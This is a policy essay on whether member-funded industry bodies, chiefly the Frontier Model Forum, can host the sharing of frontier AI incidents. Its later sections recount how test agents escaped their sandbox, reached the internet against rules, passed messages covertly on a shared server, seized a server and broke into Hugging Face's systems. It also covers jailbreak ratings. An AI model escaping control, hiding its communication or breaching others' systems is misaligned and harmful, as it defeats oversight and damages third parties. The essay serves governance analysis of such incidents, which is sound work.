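# Member-funded industry bodies as hosts for sharing frontier AI incidents

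## What an incident-sharing body does and who pays for it

An incident-sharing body collects reports of attacks, failures and near-accidents from the companies in an industry and passes the useful parts on to others who face the same danger. American banks, telephone companies and power utilities have had such bodies since around 2000. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in July 2023. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) fund and govern it, so there is some doubt about how far it can help anyone else or act against one of them.

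A breach in July 2026 suggests who needs the facts after an incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, reported a security incident in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). One model was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased system. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI and was amazed that the models had carried out the whole breach autonomously.

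OpenAI had to find out how its models had escaped, and Hugging Face had to find out what they had accessed. Rival developers had reason to check their own test environments. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies, and that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to understand what had happened. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The public, including everyone who downloads models from Hugging Face, had an interest in knowing whether such an incident could happen again.

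The law did little to spread this information. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that California officials put the breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Rivals could learn how the models got out only if somebody chose to tell them.

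### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among several parties, usually by choice and in both directions. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened, and is usually required by law. Incident response is containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering. The affected company's own staff do most of this work, under time pressure.

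In the July case, OpenAI's notice to the EU was an example of reporting. Whatever Hugging Face's engineers did to shut the models out was incident response. If OpenAI sent Google a technical account of how the models escaped, that was sharing. A sharing arrangement of any size needs a host, an organisation that employs the staff, holds the data and sets the rules.

The dispute over where mandatory reporting should end and voluntary sharing should begin is mainly about near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as an incident any event that caused harm or could have, but acknowledges that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. The Forum's brief would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, on the grounds that broad reporting duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Kara wants mandatory reporting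 to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members are the companies that would have to file those reports, but its worry about volume is reasonable. The Forum also argues in its brief that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, two days after the brief came out, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". If the law requires companies to report fewer near misses, more will depend on how the voluntary host behaves.

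### Where the sharing centres came from

The usual model for an incident-sharing body is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector warn each other about security threats. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes an ISAC or similar body for AI.

The idea goes back to *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63, which President Clinton signed on 22 May of that year to protect banks, power grids, telephone networks and other critical infrastructure from attack. It instructed officials to encourage infrastructure owners to create a centre for "gathering, analyzing, appropriately sanitizing and disseminating" information. Industry would decide how the centre worked, and the centre would pass what it learned to industry and to a new FBI unit for infrastructure threats. The directive offered the Centers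 for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model of a body with technical expertise, good statistics and a historical archive but no regulatory or law-enforcement role. It gave officials 180 days to identify ways of helping such a centre start up, but its passage on the centre does not settle who would pay after that.

Clinton's directive described a single centre, but industry built a separate one for each sector. An existing coordinating centre for telecommunications took on the role in early 2000, according to NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee. By January 2001 banking and electric power also had ISACs, and nineteen technology companies had just formed another, as Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reported. Centres for surface transport, water, highways and real estate followed between May 2002 and April 2003, according to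 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

From early on, the centres had trouble recruiting members and funding their work. Nextgov's *Security net becomes tougher sell* (2003) found that ISAC leaders were spending most of their energy on making a better business case for joining, while companies feared that describing an attack on themselves would make them lose a competitive advantage or bring a lawsuit. In April 2004, GAO listed the centres' challenges, including getting a larger share of each sector to join, building trust, and funding operations.

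In February 2015 President Obama widened the range of sharing bodies that the US government would encourage. Many companies had found it hard to develop effective ones, according to *Information Sharing*, a fact sheet by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) therefore told the Department of Homeland Security to encourage "information sharing and analysis organizations", or ISAOs, which people could form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a particular emerging threat. Members could be public or private, and the body itself could run for profit. The order also provided for an outside organisation to write voluntary common standards for ISAOs, covering areas such as contracts, operating procedures and privacy. A handful of AI developers could therefore set up an ISAO without AI first being declared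 a critical sector. The order would not oblige them to admit outsiders or publish what they found.

### What members send and how far it travels

Suppose a bank's staff notice a run of forged emails carrying a malicious attachment. They send their ISAC the senders' addresses and a digital fingerprint of the file. Analysts there check the material, remove anything that identifies the bank, and send an alert to the other members, whose security teams block the same senders and file. Each member contributes money and reports of its own incidents, and in return learns about the other members' incidents.

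Sanitising, in PDD-63's sense, means removing names, and it is the main reassurance for a nervous member. It protects members less in a small group. An alert that "a member" has seen an attack gives little away when there are hundreds of banks, but with only six AI developers, a description of how a model misbehaved could easily point to the company that built it.

The sender can also control how far a message goes by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Incident responders have used these labels in some form for about two decades. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) describes the current version.

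| Label | Who may have the message | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | No |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation | Only with the sender's permission |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Only as a client, or with permission |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but no public channel | Yes, if it belongs to that community |
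| CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

If a company sends an AMBER message to an ISAC, the centre's management may pass it to members, but members may not pass it to a non-member in the same sector unless that firm is a client with a need to know. If the message is marked AMBER+STRICT, the management needs the sender's permission before sharing it with members. However, CISA's guide lets government security staff and corporate security teams use restricted information to protect outside organisations without showing them the document.

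The Traffic Light Protocol has no legal force, but a host can write it into its own rules and narrow it. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, part of the operating rules of the financial sector's centre, allows GREEN information to go to other members, trusted government and infrastructure partners, and contracted service providers. CISA's guide allows much wider sharing, because it takes "community" to mean the whole cyber-defence community unless the sender defines it.

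Under either version the sender picks the label, so a developer that has had an accident with its own model decides, at least at first, whether anyone beyond the original recipients hears about it. The Forum argues for this kind of protection in its brief, saying that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive loss or legal liability. That seems right, since a host that published every submission would probably soon receive very few. But the promise of confidentiality that encourages companies to report incidents also makes it hard for the host to disclose anything about them.

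Competitors who exchange technical details can look like a cartel to antitrust authorities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests the antitrust exemption that Congress wrote for cyber threats in 2015 as a model for AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the 2015 exemption may not cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in a model's training data). Companies also fear liability, because a written account of what went wrong may become evidence against them in a lawsuit.

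### Who pays, and what the host then depends on

A host has to employ analysts and run a secure system. The simplest way to fund this is to charge every member the same fee. No company can then threaten to withdraw more than an equal share of the budget, although with six members that is still a sixth. An equal fee also leaves the host either short of money or closed to small firms that won't pay it. Fees that rise with a member's size solve that problem but make the host depend on its biggest payers. Under either arrangement, giving outsiders free warnings weakens their reason to join.

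A government grant removes that objection, because the host no longer has to sell anything. States looked for federal money early for this reason. In 2003 Harry Lanphear, the chief information officer of Maine, was trying to set up a centre for the states, and told Nextgov that "State budgets are tight, no doubt about that". A host on a grant can risk offending the companies it serves, but it has to keep the goodwill of the officials and legislators who renew the money, and they may lose interest or want something in return.

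A compulsory levy legally requires every firm in an industry to pay. Its main advantage is that firms cannot punish the host by resigning. However, the host then depends on whoever sets the levy, and the industry will lobby them.

A dominant funder is a member whose money, data or reputation the body could not easily do without, and for an AI host the data may well matter most. If OpenAI left the Forum, the other members would lose a direct source of news about incidents like the one in July, however much OpenAI had been paying. A levy would not fix this, because a company can pay it in full and still share nothing useful.

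### Three questions for any host

How much a host's dependence matters is best judged by what the host has done. Three questions apply equally to a bank's sharing centre, a nuclear industry body and the Forum:

1. Can non-members receive and submit information in time to act?
2. Has the body published an unwelcome finding about a named member?
3. Has it imposed a cost on a dominant funder?

A non-member is anyone affected by an incident who does not belong to the body, such as a smaller developer, a victim, a researcher or a government. A body counts as sharing with non-members only if they have a working way to send in reports and receive warnings while they can still act on them, so an annual summary of trends does not count. Warnings may be needed within hours during a live break-in, while a few weeks might be soon enough for a jailbreak, a repeatable trick that makes a model produce what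 its safeguards should block.

An unwelcome finding is a conclusion that would embarrass a member or expose it to legal or commercial harm. It counts only if the host itself reached it and published it, naming the member, where anyone can read it. Statistics about unnamed companies and members' own disclosures don't count. In September 2026 OpenAI described six more cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but these disclosures are not findings by its industry body.

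Penalties here include fines, suspensions, expulsions, and expensive repairs that a member made because the host insisted. The penalty has to fall on a member the host could hardly do without, since expelling a small firm that had stopped paying its dues would prove little. If the bylaws let the host expel members but it has never done so, the rating is "perhaps" at most.

A lack of public findings or penalties is weak evidence either way about whether a host is effective. Because the channel is confidential, a host that had privately forced a powerful member to fix a dangerous flaw would look much the same from outside as one that had done nothing. This is especially true of the Forum, whose members signed their sharing agreement only in March 2025. The same lack is stronger evidence for a body with a history of incidents going back decades, because over that time former employees talk and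 court cases make documents public.

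## The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Forum signed an agreement to share certain kinds of safety information with the others. The Forum announced it on 28 March in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its staff had spent about a year with the companies' technical experts and lawyers, working out what members could share and what legal protection they would need. The Forum had also tried out sharing with material that members were publishing anyway, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports.

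The agreement is voluntary. The Forum wrote in its progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that the agreement "enables signatories to share" information. None of the Forum's descriptions of the agreement includes a deadline or a minimum contribution, so a member could apparently sign it and read what others share without contributing anything.

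The agreement's text does not appear to be public. The Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* summarises the agreement without linking to it, and the Forum's list of *Publications* does not include it. The public summaries don't explain whether a member can send a report to some members and withhold it from others, what happens to a member that misuses a report, or whether a company that leaves can keep what it has received. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* covers personal data that the Forum handles in its information-sharing activities. At least some of the material therefore seems to pass through the Forum, which would make it a host in the full sense and not only a meeting place.

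### What members can share

Information shared under the agreement has to fit one of three categories, which the Forum has described in nearly the same words since 2025. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning, and the Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without authorisation, and a report might describe the attacker, the method or the technical traces of the attack. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

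The Forum limits all three to matters unique to frontier AI, and it set up the channel mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for advanced cyberattacks. This excludes much of what people worry about in AI. For example, the agreement probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm, even if many companies' chatbots did the same.

### Whether a developer's own accident counts

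The categories fit an attack on a model much better than they fit an accident caused by one. If a model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, other developers would want to know how it got out, what capabilities it showed, whose systems it entered, and what the staff running the test got wrong.

The model's offensive hacking and autonomy are plainly capabilities of concern, because the Forum names both as examples. Its escape is harder to classify. A hole in a test environment might count as a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that compromises a model's safety, but the Forum's examples all involve someone trying to get past a model's safeguards. If the hole was an ordinary configuration mistake, it might not be unique to frontier AI either. The threats category doesn't fit, because it covers attacks on a model, and here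 the model was the attacker. None of the three descriptions obviously covers the victim's identity or the staff's mistakes.

A developer could therefore tell its rivals that its new model is good at breaking out of test environments without disclosing that the model had broken out of one and into someone's servers. A broad reading of "weaknesses" would cover more incidents, and the unpublished text may well be broader than the summaries. But the omission is awkward for the Forum because it wants most near misses left to voluntary channels, and its own channel has no category for them.

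### What recipients can do with it

The agreement also limits what a company can do with another member's information. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
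| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own model) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
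| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot anomalies, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The list is meant to stop members from using each other's reports for commercial advantage. If Google shares a report describing a dangerous capability of Gemini, Meta may use it to test its own model for the same capability, but not to make its model better at the task. Without such a rule, few companies would describe their most advanced models to their closest competitors. The limits probably also help with antitrust law, since they give the companies a record that they exchanged the information only for safety purposes.

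None of the nine uses plainly allows a recipient to warn anyone else. If Microsoft learned through the channel about a jailbreak in Anthropic's model, and found that it also worked on a small developer's model that hospitals use, Microsoft could fix its own systems. But warning the small developer would be hard to fit under any of the headings, except possibly safety research. The entry on incident response is about planning ahead, and the one on vulnerability assessment covers only the recipient's own systems. Anthropic would presumably remain free to tell anyone about its own jailbreak. The full agreement may also contain an exception for emergencies, and if it does, the Forum could publish that clause without losing anything.

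### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this information had helped companies make their models safer. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements across the member firms.

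Neither account includes any figures. The Forum has not disclosed how many items members shared, how long they took to share them, or how many items led a recipient to change something. It hasn't named the contributors either, so one company might have supplied nearly everything while the other five read it. The Forum's wording could describe either a busy weekly exchange or a handful of files in a year.

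There are decent reasons for withholding some of this. The Forum has six members, and a table of contributions by company might lead journalists to treat the most open company as the most dangerous one. But the Forum could publish the total number of contributions, and the median time between a company's discovery of a jailbreak and its notice to the others, without embarrassing anyone. In May it promised to publish more lessons over the coming months. Until it does, nobody outside can check its claim of concrete improvements, though the claim is believable because security teams can usually act on a working jailbreak.

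### The pilot with non-members

The Forum intended the members-only channel as a first step. Its founding mandate, which it still quotes, was to set up ways of sharing information among companies, governments and other stakeholders. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot voluntary sharing with parties outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to build other channels with governments and others as needed, and to pass on tools that were too sensitive to publish. In May it said it was working to bring in other frontier companies and exploring what it might share with governments.

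xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one obvious candidate for the pilot. It isn't a member of the Forum, but it builds frontier models and agreed in May 2026 to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to them (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Including xAI would give the Forum's channel another source of incidents without the Forum having to solve the harder problem of what to tell people who don't build frontier models.

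There is no public sign that the pilot has begun, though the Forum could have started it confidentially. The Forum's publications list, whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, doesn't mention it. When the Forum released a new framework in November, it invited outside comments but didn't mention any outside participants in the sharing channel. Even if the pilot has begun, the people who most urgently need warnings are far from being included. A company like Hugging Face, which mainly distributes other people's models, might not qualify for a pilot that starts with frontier developers.

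### Sharing against a common opponent

The best-documented use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, which means training a rival model on a company's model outputs in violation of that company's terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. In February, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published material on distillation within eleven days, and the Forum had published its own brief on the subject.

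Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the safety argument to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. Meserole (2026) explained in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that a copied model gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, so anyone who obtains the copy can use it for attacks that the original would refuse to help with. In the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Meserole added that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from perhaps 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that he thought distillation had contributed.

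The safety argument is a good one, but the companies would have wanted to stop the copying anyway, because each had spent heavily on a model that someone else was reproducing cheaply. Reporting a copying attempt also does little harm to a company's reputation, since the culprit is an outsider and the attempt suggests the model was worth copying. An accident report is much harder to send, because the sender is at fault and the readers are its competitors. The distillation work shows that the channel can carry sensitive information between rivals, and it may build some trust among the people who use it, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI would use the same channel to report its own mistakes to Google.

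The companies' lawyers limited even this cooperation. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law". Members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. Companies acting alone were not restricted in this way. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, testified that in January Google had taken down a network of disguised internet connections used by more than 500 threat actors, some of them for malicious distillation. The six companies would probably be even more hesitant to act jointly against one of their own than against a foreign copier, because a group of competitors that punishes another competitor can look like an illegal boycott, whatever its motives.

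### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The Forum's most useful product for outsiders so far may be its system for rating jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced version 1.0, which rates how dangerous a jailbreak is when it unlocks a model's hacking abilities. Ferreira (2026) reported on the announcement in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November 2026 and compared the framework to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to grade software flaws.

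The method combines scores for capability gain (how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do), capability scope (how wide a range of abilities it unlocks), ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely resemble the four scales in a draft Anthropic had published four months earlier, when it put its Fable 5 model back into service. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that draft on 3 July. The Forum's announcement doesn't credit Anthropic with the design.

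In Anthropic's draft, assessors score a jailbreak on each scale, and the total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores.

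Under that last rule, the same jailbreak can receive different ratings at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the company's safeguards work, since a safeguard could fail completely and the failure would still rate zero.

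Officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the Forum's announcement. Meta, the sixth member, did not supply a quotation, and the Forum gave no reason. The reason may be as minor as a missed deadline. Three of the five officials quoted sit on the Forum's board, and none of the endorsements came from outside the membership.

Outsiders can email comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review them "in consultation with our members" and include what it considers relevant in an updated version. It has not promised to publish the comments or to explain why it rejected any. This falls well short of a government agency's normal consultation on a rule. It is still more than the Forum has offered on the sharing agreement, whose text outsiders can't read.

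A framework like this could eventually produce unwelcome findings, such as a published rating of 4 for a jailbreak of a named member's model. For now, the Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it has not committed to publishing ratings of particular models. Its announcement gives researchers an address for comments on the framework, but not one for submitting jailbreaks. Anthropic has a programme for researchers who find jailbreaks in Fable 5, but someone who finds one that works on several companies' models would still have to approach each company separately.

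### Who controls the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. These organizations exist to advance the common interests of an industry, and they are allowed to lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying and says its work benefits the public.

A board of company representatives oversees the executive director. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, it has six members, one from each company. Most work in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's runs frontier policy and public affairs. They are sensible choices for a body that writes best-practice papers, but their day jobs would also suffer most if the Forum published something damaging about their employers.

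Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American non-profits, has the Forum's return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024. Each voting member could appoint one director. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, but for tax purposes that mostly means the Forum didn't pay them. According to the return, the Forum also had no whistleblower policy, which a body that handles its own funders' secrets needs more than most. The organisation was new, and its first employee after the executive director arrived only in March 2024, so it may have adopted a policy since.

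To join, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines frontier models fairly generously, as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Under the 2024 rules on its *Membership* page, an applicant also had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for dealing with them. It needed a safety review process that could delay or halt a release, and had to support outside evaluations. It also had to commit to take part in and fund the Forum's activities for at least three years.

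A careless developer would have trouble meeting some of these conditions for joining. But the published criteria don't specify who checks that a member still meets them, or what happens if it doesn't. They also exclude anyone who only uses, studies or is harmed by frontier models.

#### The money

The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Member fees fund its work. If all six members paid the same amount in 2025, each contributed $500,000, a sixth of the budget.

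The Forum has not published how its dues are split, but the earlier tax return gives some support to the guess that the fees are equal. It shows exactly $2 million in membership dues, which would be four fees of $500,000, and the Forum had four members that year until Amazon and Meta joined in late May. The return also shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which could be one company's fee. The founders could still have agreed on another arrangement that happens to produce round numbers.

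If the guess is right, no member dominates the Forum through money alone. Losing a member would hurt the Forum but probably wouldn't close it. At the end of its first year it had a reserve of about $975,000 in net assets, nearly as much as it had spent that year, though its spending has presumably grown since. The three-year commitment should also discourage sudden departures, at least among newer members.

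If a company left, its incident reports and reputation would be harder for the Forum to replace than its fee. A company the size of Google or Amazon could easily pay $500,000 a year to stay a member while ignoring the Forum.

The Forum does handle some money from other sources. It helps run the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors paid for. It took over the fund's management after the previous administrator announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One grant supported a test of whether AI models can give practical help with virology experiments, which regulators and academics can now use. So the Forum can serve outsiders by supporting research. This is easier than telling them about a member's accident, because a general test doesn't embarrass any company unless someone publishes the scores.

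### The advisory board that disappeared

The founders originally planned to bring outsiders into the Forum's governance. At its launch in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. Trade press coverage, such as Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), repeated the promise.

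In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum wrote on its website that a planned global advisory board, including leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By 2026 the Forum had removed the mention of the advisory board from the page but kept the neighbouring sentence about the executive director and the companies' operating board almost word for word.

The Forum doesn't seem to have explained why. Its list of news, which goes back to the launch, has no announcement that it appointed the board or dropped the idea, and the annual report doesn't mention a board. The reason may be innocent. The Forum had hardly any staff in its first year, and it may have decided that working groups with outside experts, which it does hold on biosafety, were more useful than a board of eminent people meeting twice a year. The members may also have been reluctant to let outsiders see confidential information.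 Another small edit points weakly in the same direction. In 2024 one of the Forum's three aims was to advance "independent research", but by 2026 that aim no longer included the word "independent".

An advisory board could not have published findings or disciplined a member company, but its members could have asked at meetings why the pilot had not started and resigned publicly if they disliked the answer. Everyone in the Forum's published governance structure who could do that now works for a member company or for the Forum itself.

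### The argument over narrow, confidential sharing

The Forum's reasons for keeping the channel narrow are mostly practical. If the channel covers only a few well-defined subjects, each company can send the engineers who work on them, and those engineers receive information they can use. Under a vague mandate, they would receive too many reports that lack context. The Forum also warns in its May brief that vague mandates lead to under-sharing, because if nobody has decided who should receive a given kind of information, it never reaches the people who most need it.

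Confidentiality reassures the companies and also protects the public, because someone could use a working jailbreak to cause harm. Sharing with more recipients makes a leak more likely.

In June Meserole made a similar argument to Congress. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, the ISACs and the companies' individual arrangements with government, "rather than creating entirely new channels". He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He also wanted channels to favour meaningful signals over volume.

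Meserole said that he was not advocating specific policies, and answering a committee's questions is not lobbying in the ordinary sense. But he heads an existing channel and was advising against creating new ones while the federal government was considering its own AI sharing centre. His point about speed still deserves some weight, because the Forum took about a year to negotiate terms that six companies would sign, and a new body would have to start that work again.

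Critics of voluntary arrangements spoke at the same hearing. Representative Seth Magaziner said the country was "crossing our fingers" and hoping AI developers would do the right thing with powerful new models. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted to replace voluntary pledges with legal duties that carried real consequences. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that AI companies would be open with the public if an autonomous system disrupted a city's water supply. They were not discussing the Forum's agreement in particular, but the same objections apply to it. *Tech giants link hands to praise open AI models* reports that after the July breach, the Open Security AI Alliance argued that frontier labs could not be trusted to secure sensitive systems. The alliance promotes open models, so it had an interest in making that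 argument.

Meserole provided some of the best evidence for the critics. He told Congress that AI-assisted hacking would hit small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard. These operators cannot join the Forum. He also complained that new AI abilities had surprised policymakers three times in three or four years, most recently with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although experts had seen each advance coming. The Forum's members had agreed to share information about such capabilities a year before Mythos appeared in April 2026, but the agreement did not include policymakers.

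The Forum could reply that ISACs already serve the water companies and hospitals, and that individual developers already brief the government. This reply works only if information can pass from the Forum's channel to ISACs and the government, and none of the nine permitted uses clearly provides for that. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some information than for the rest. Publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be reckless, but attackers would gain little from a warning that tells hospitals a certain kind of AI-assisted attack has become easier and what to switch off until their suppliers have fixed it. Cybersecurity centres routinely issue such warnings, and the Forum could do the same without changing its three categories.

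### The agreement against the three questions

The agreement, as the Forum describes it, does not let non-members receive and submit information in time to act. Only members take part, and the Forum has published no procedure for a victim or researcher to submit a report and get an answer. The planned pilot could change this for a few frontier developers. For everyone else, the Forum would need at least a contact point for reports and a permitted use that covers warnings to third parties.

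There is no sign that the Forum has published an unwelcome finding about a named member. Its publications list contains general guidance, comments to government agencies, testimony and its own news. The summaries of the agreement don't mention any role for its staff in investigating an incident or judging who was at fault. Staff could presumably write such a report if a member volunteered the facts, but it would be for a board on which that member has a seat.

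**Has it penalised a dominant funder?** Again, there is no public case. A member that keeps an accident to itself has broken no published rule, because sharing is voluntary. Misusing another company's report could breach the agreement, which restricts how recipients can use what they are sent. The injured company might have a claim for breach of contract, or the Forum might be able to cut the offender off from further reports. Whether either remedy exists depends on text that the Forum has not published.

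## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

The July breach is a good test of who hears about an AI accident, how soon, and from whom, because a founding member of the Forum caused harm to a company outside it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model working on their own) away from the internet and from each other, but they exploited flaws in software on OpenAI's network and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, partly with login credentials that people had left exposed online.

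In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Such tampering was probably the main worry for people who download them.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Most of the dates in this timeline come from OpenAI's technical report.

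| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI, at around this date |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using a shared server as a message board | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and report a flaw in its software | OpenAI's security team and JFrog, the software's maker |
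| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after testing resumes | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not the source |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
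| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that agents used accounts on four other services | The public, and those account and service owners OpenAI had reached |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | The public |

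The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run was missing a file it needed and left a note on the shared server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet, which was forbidden. At about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

OpenAI had another chance to stop the agents a month later, on 27 June, when responders traced a security alert to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out, and the staff who investigated found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

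The people in charge of that repair did not know about the message board, or did not realize it mattered, although their colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the messages, but the agents soon set up a new board, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has been fairly frank about the shortcomings of its response. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that they "should" have. In the post, OpenAI also admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated warnings.

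No sharing agreement would have fixed this part of the problem, because OpenAI was very unlikely to warn Google in June about something its own security leaders hadn't grasped.

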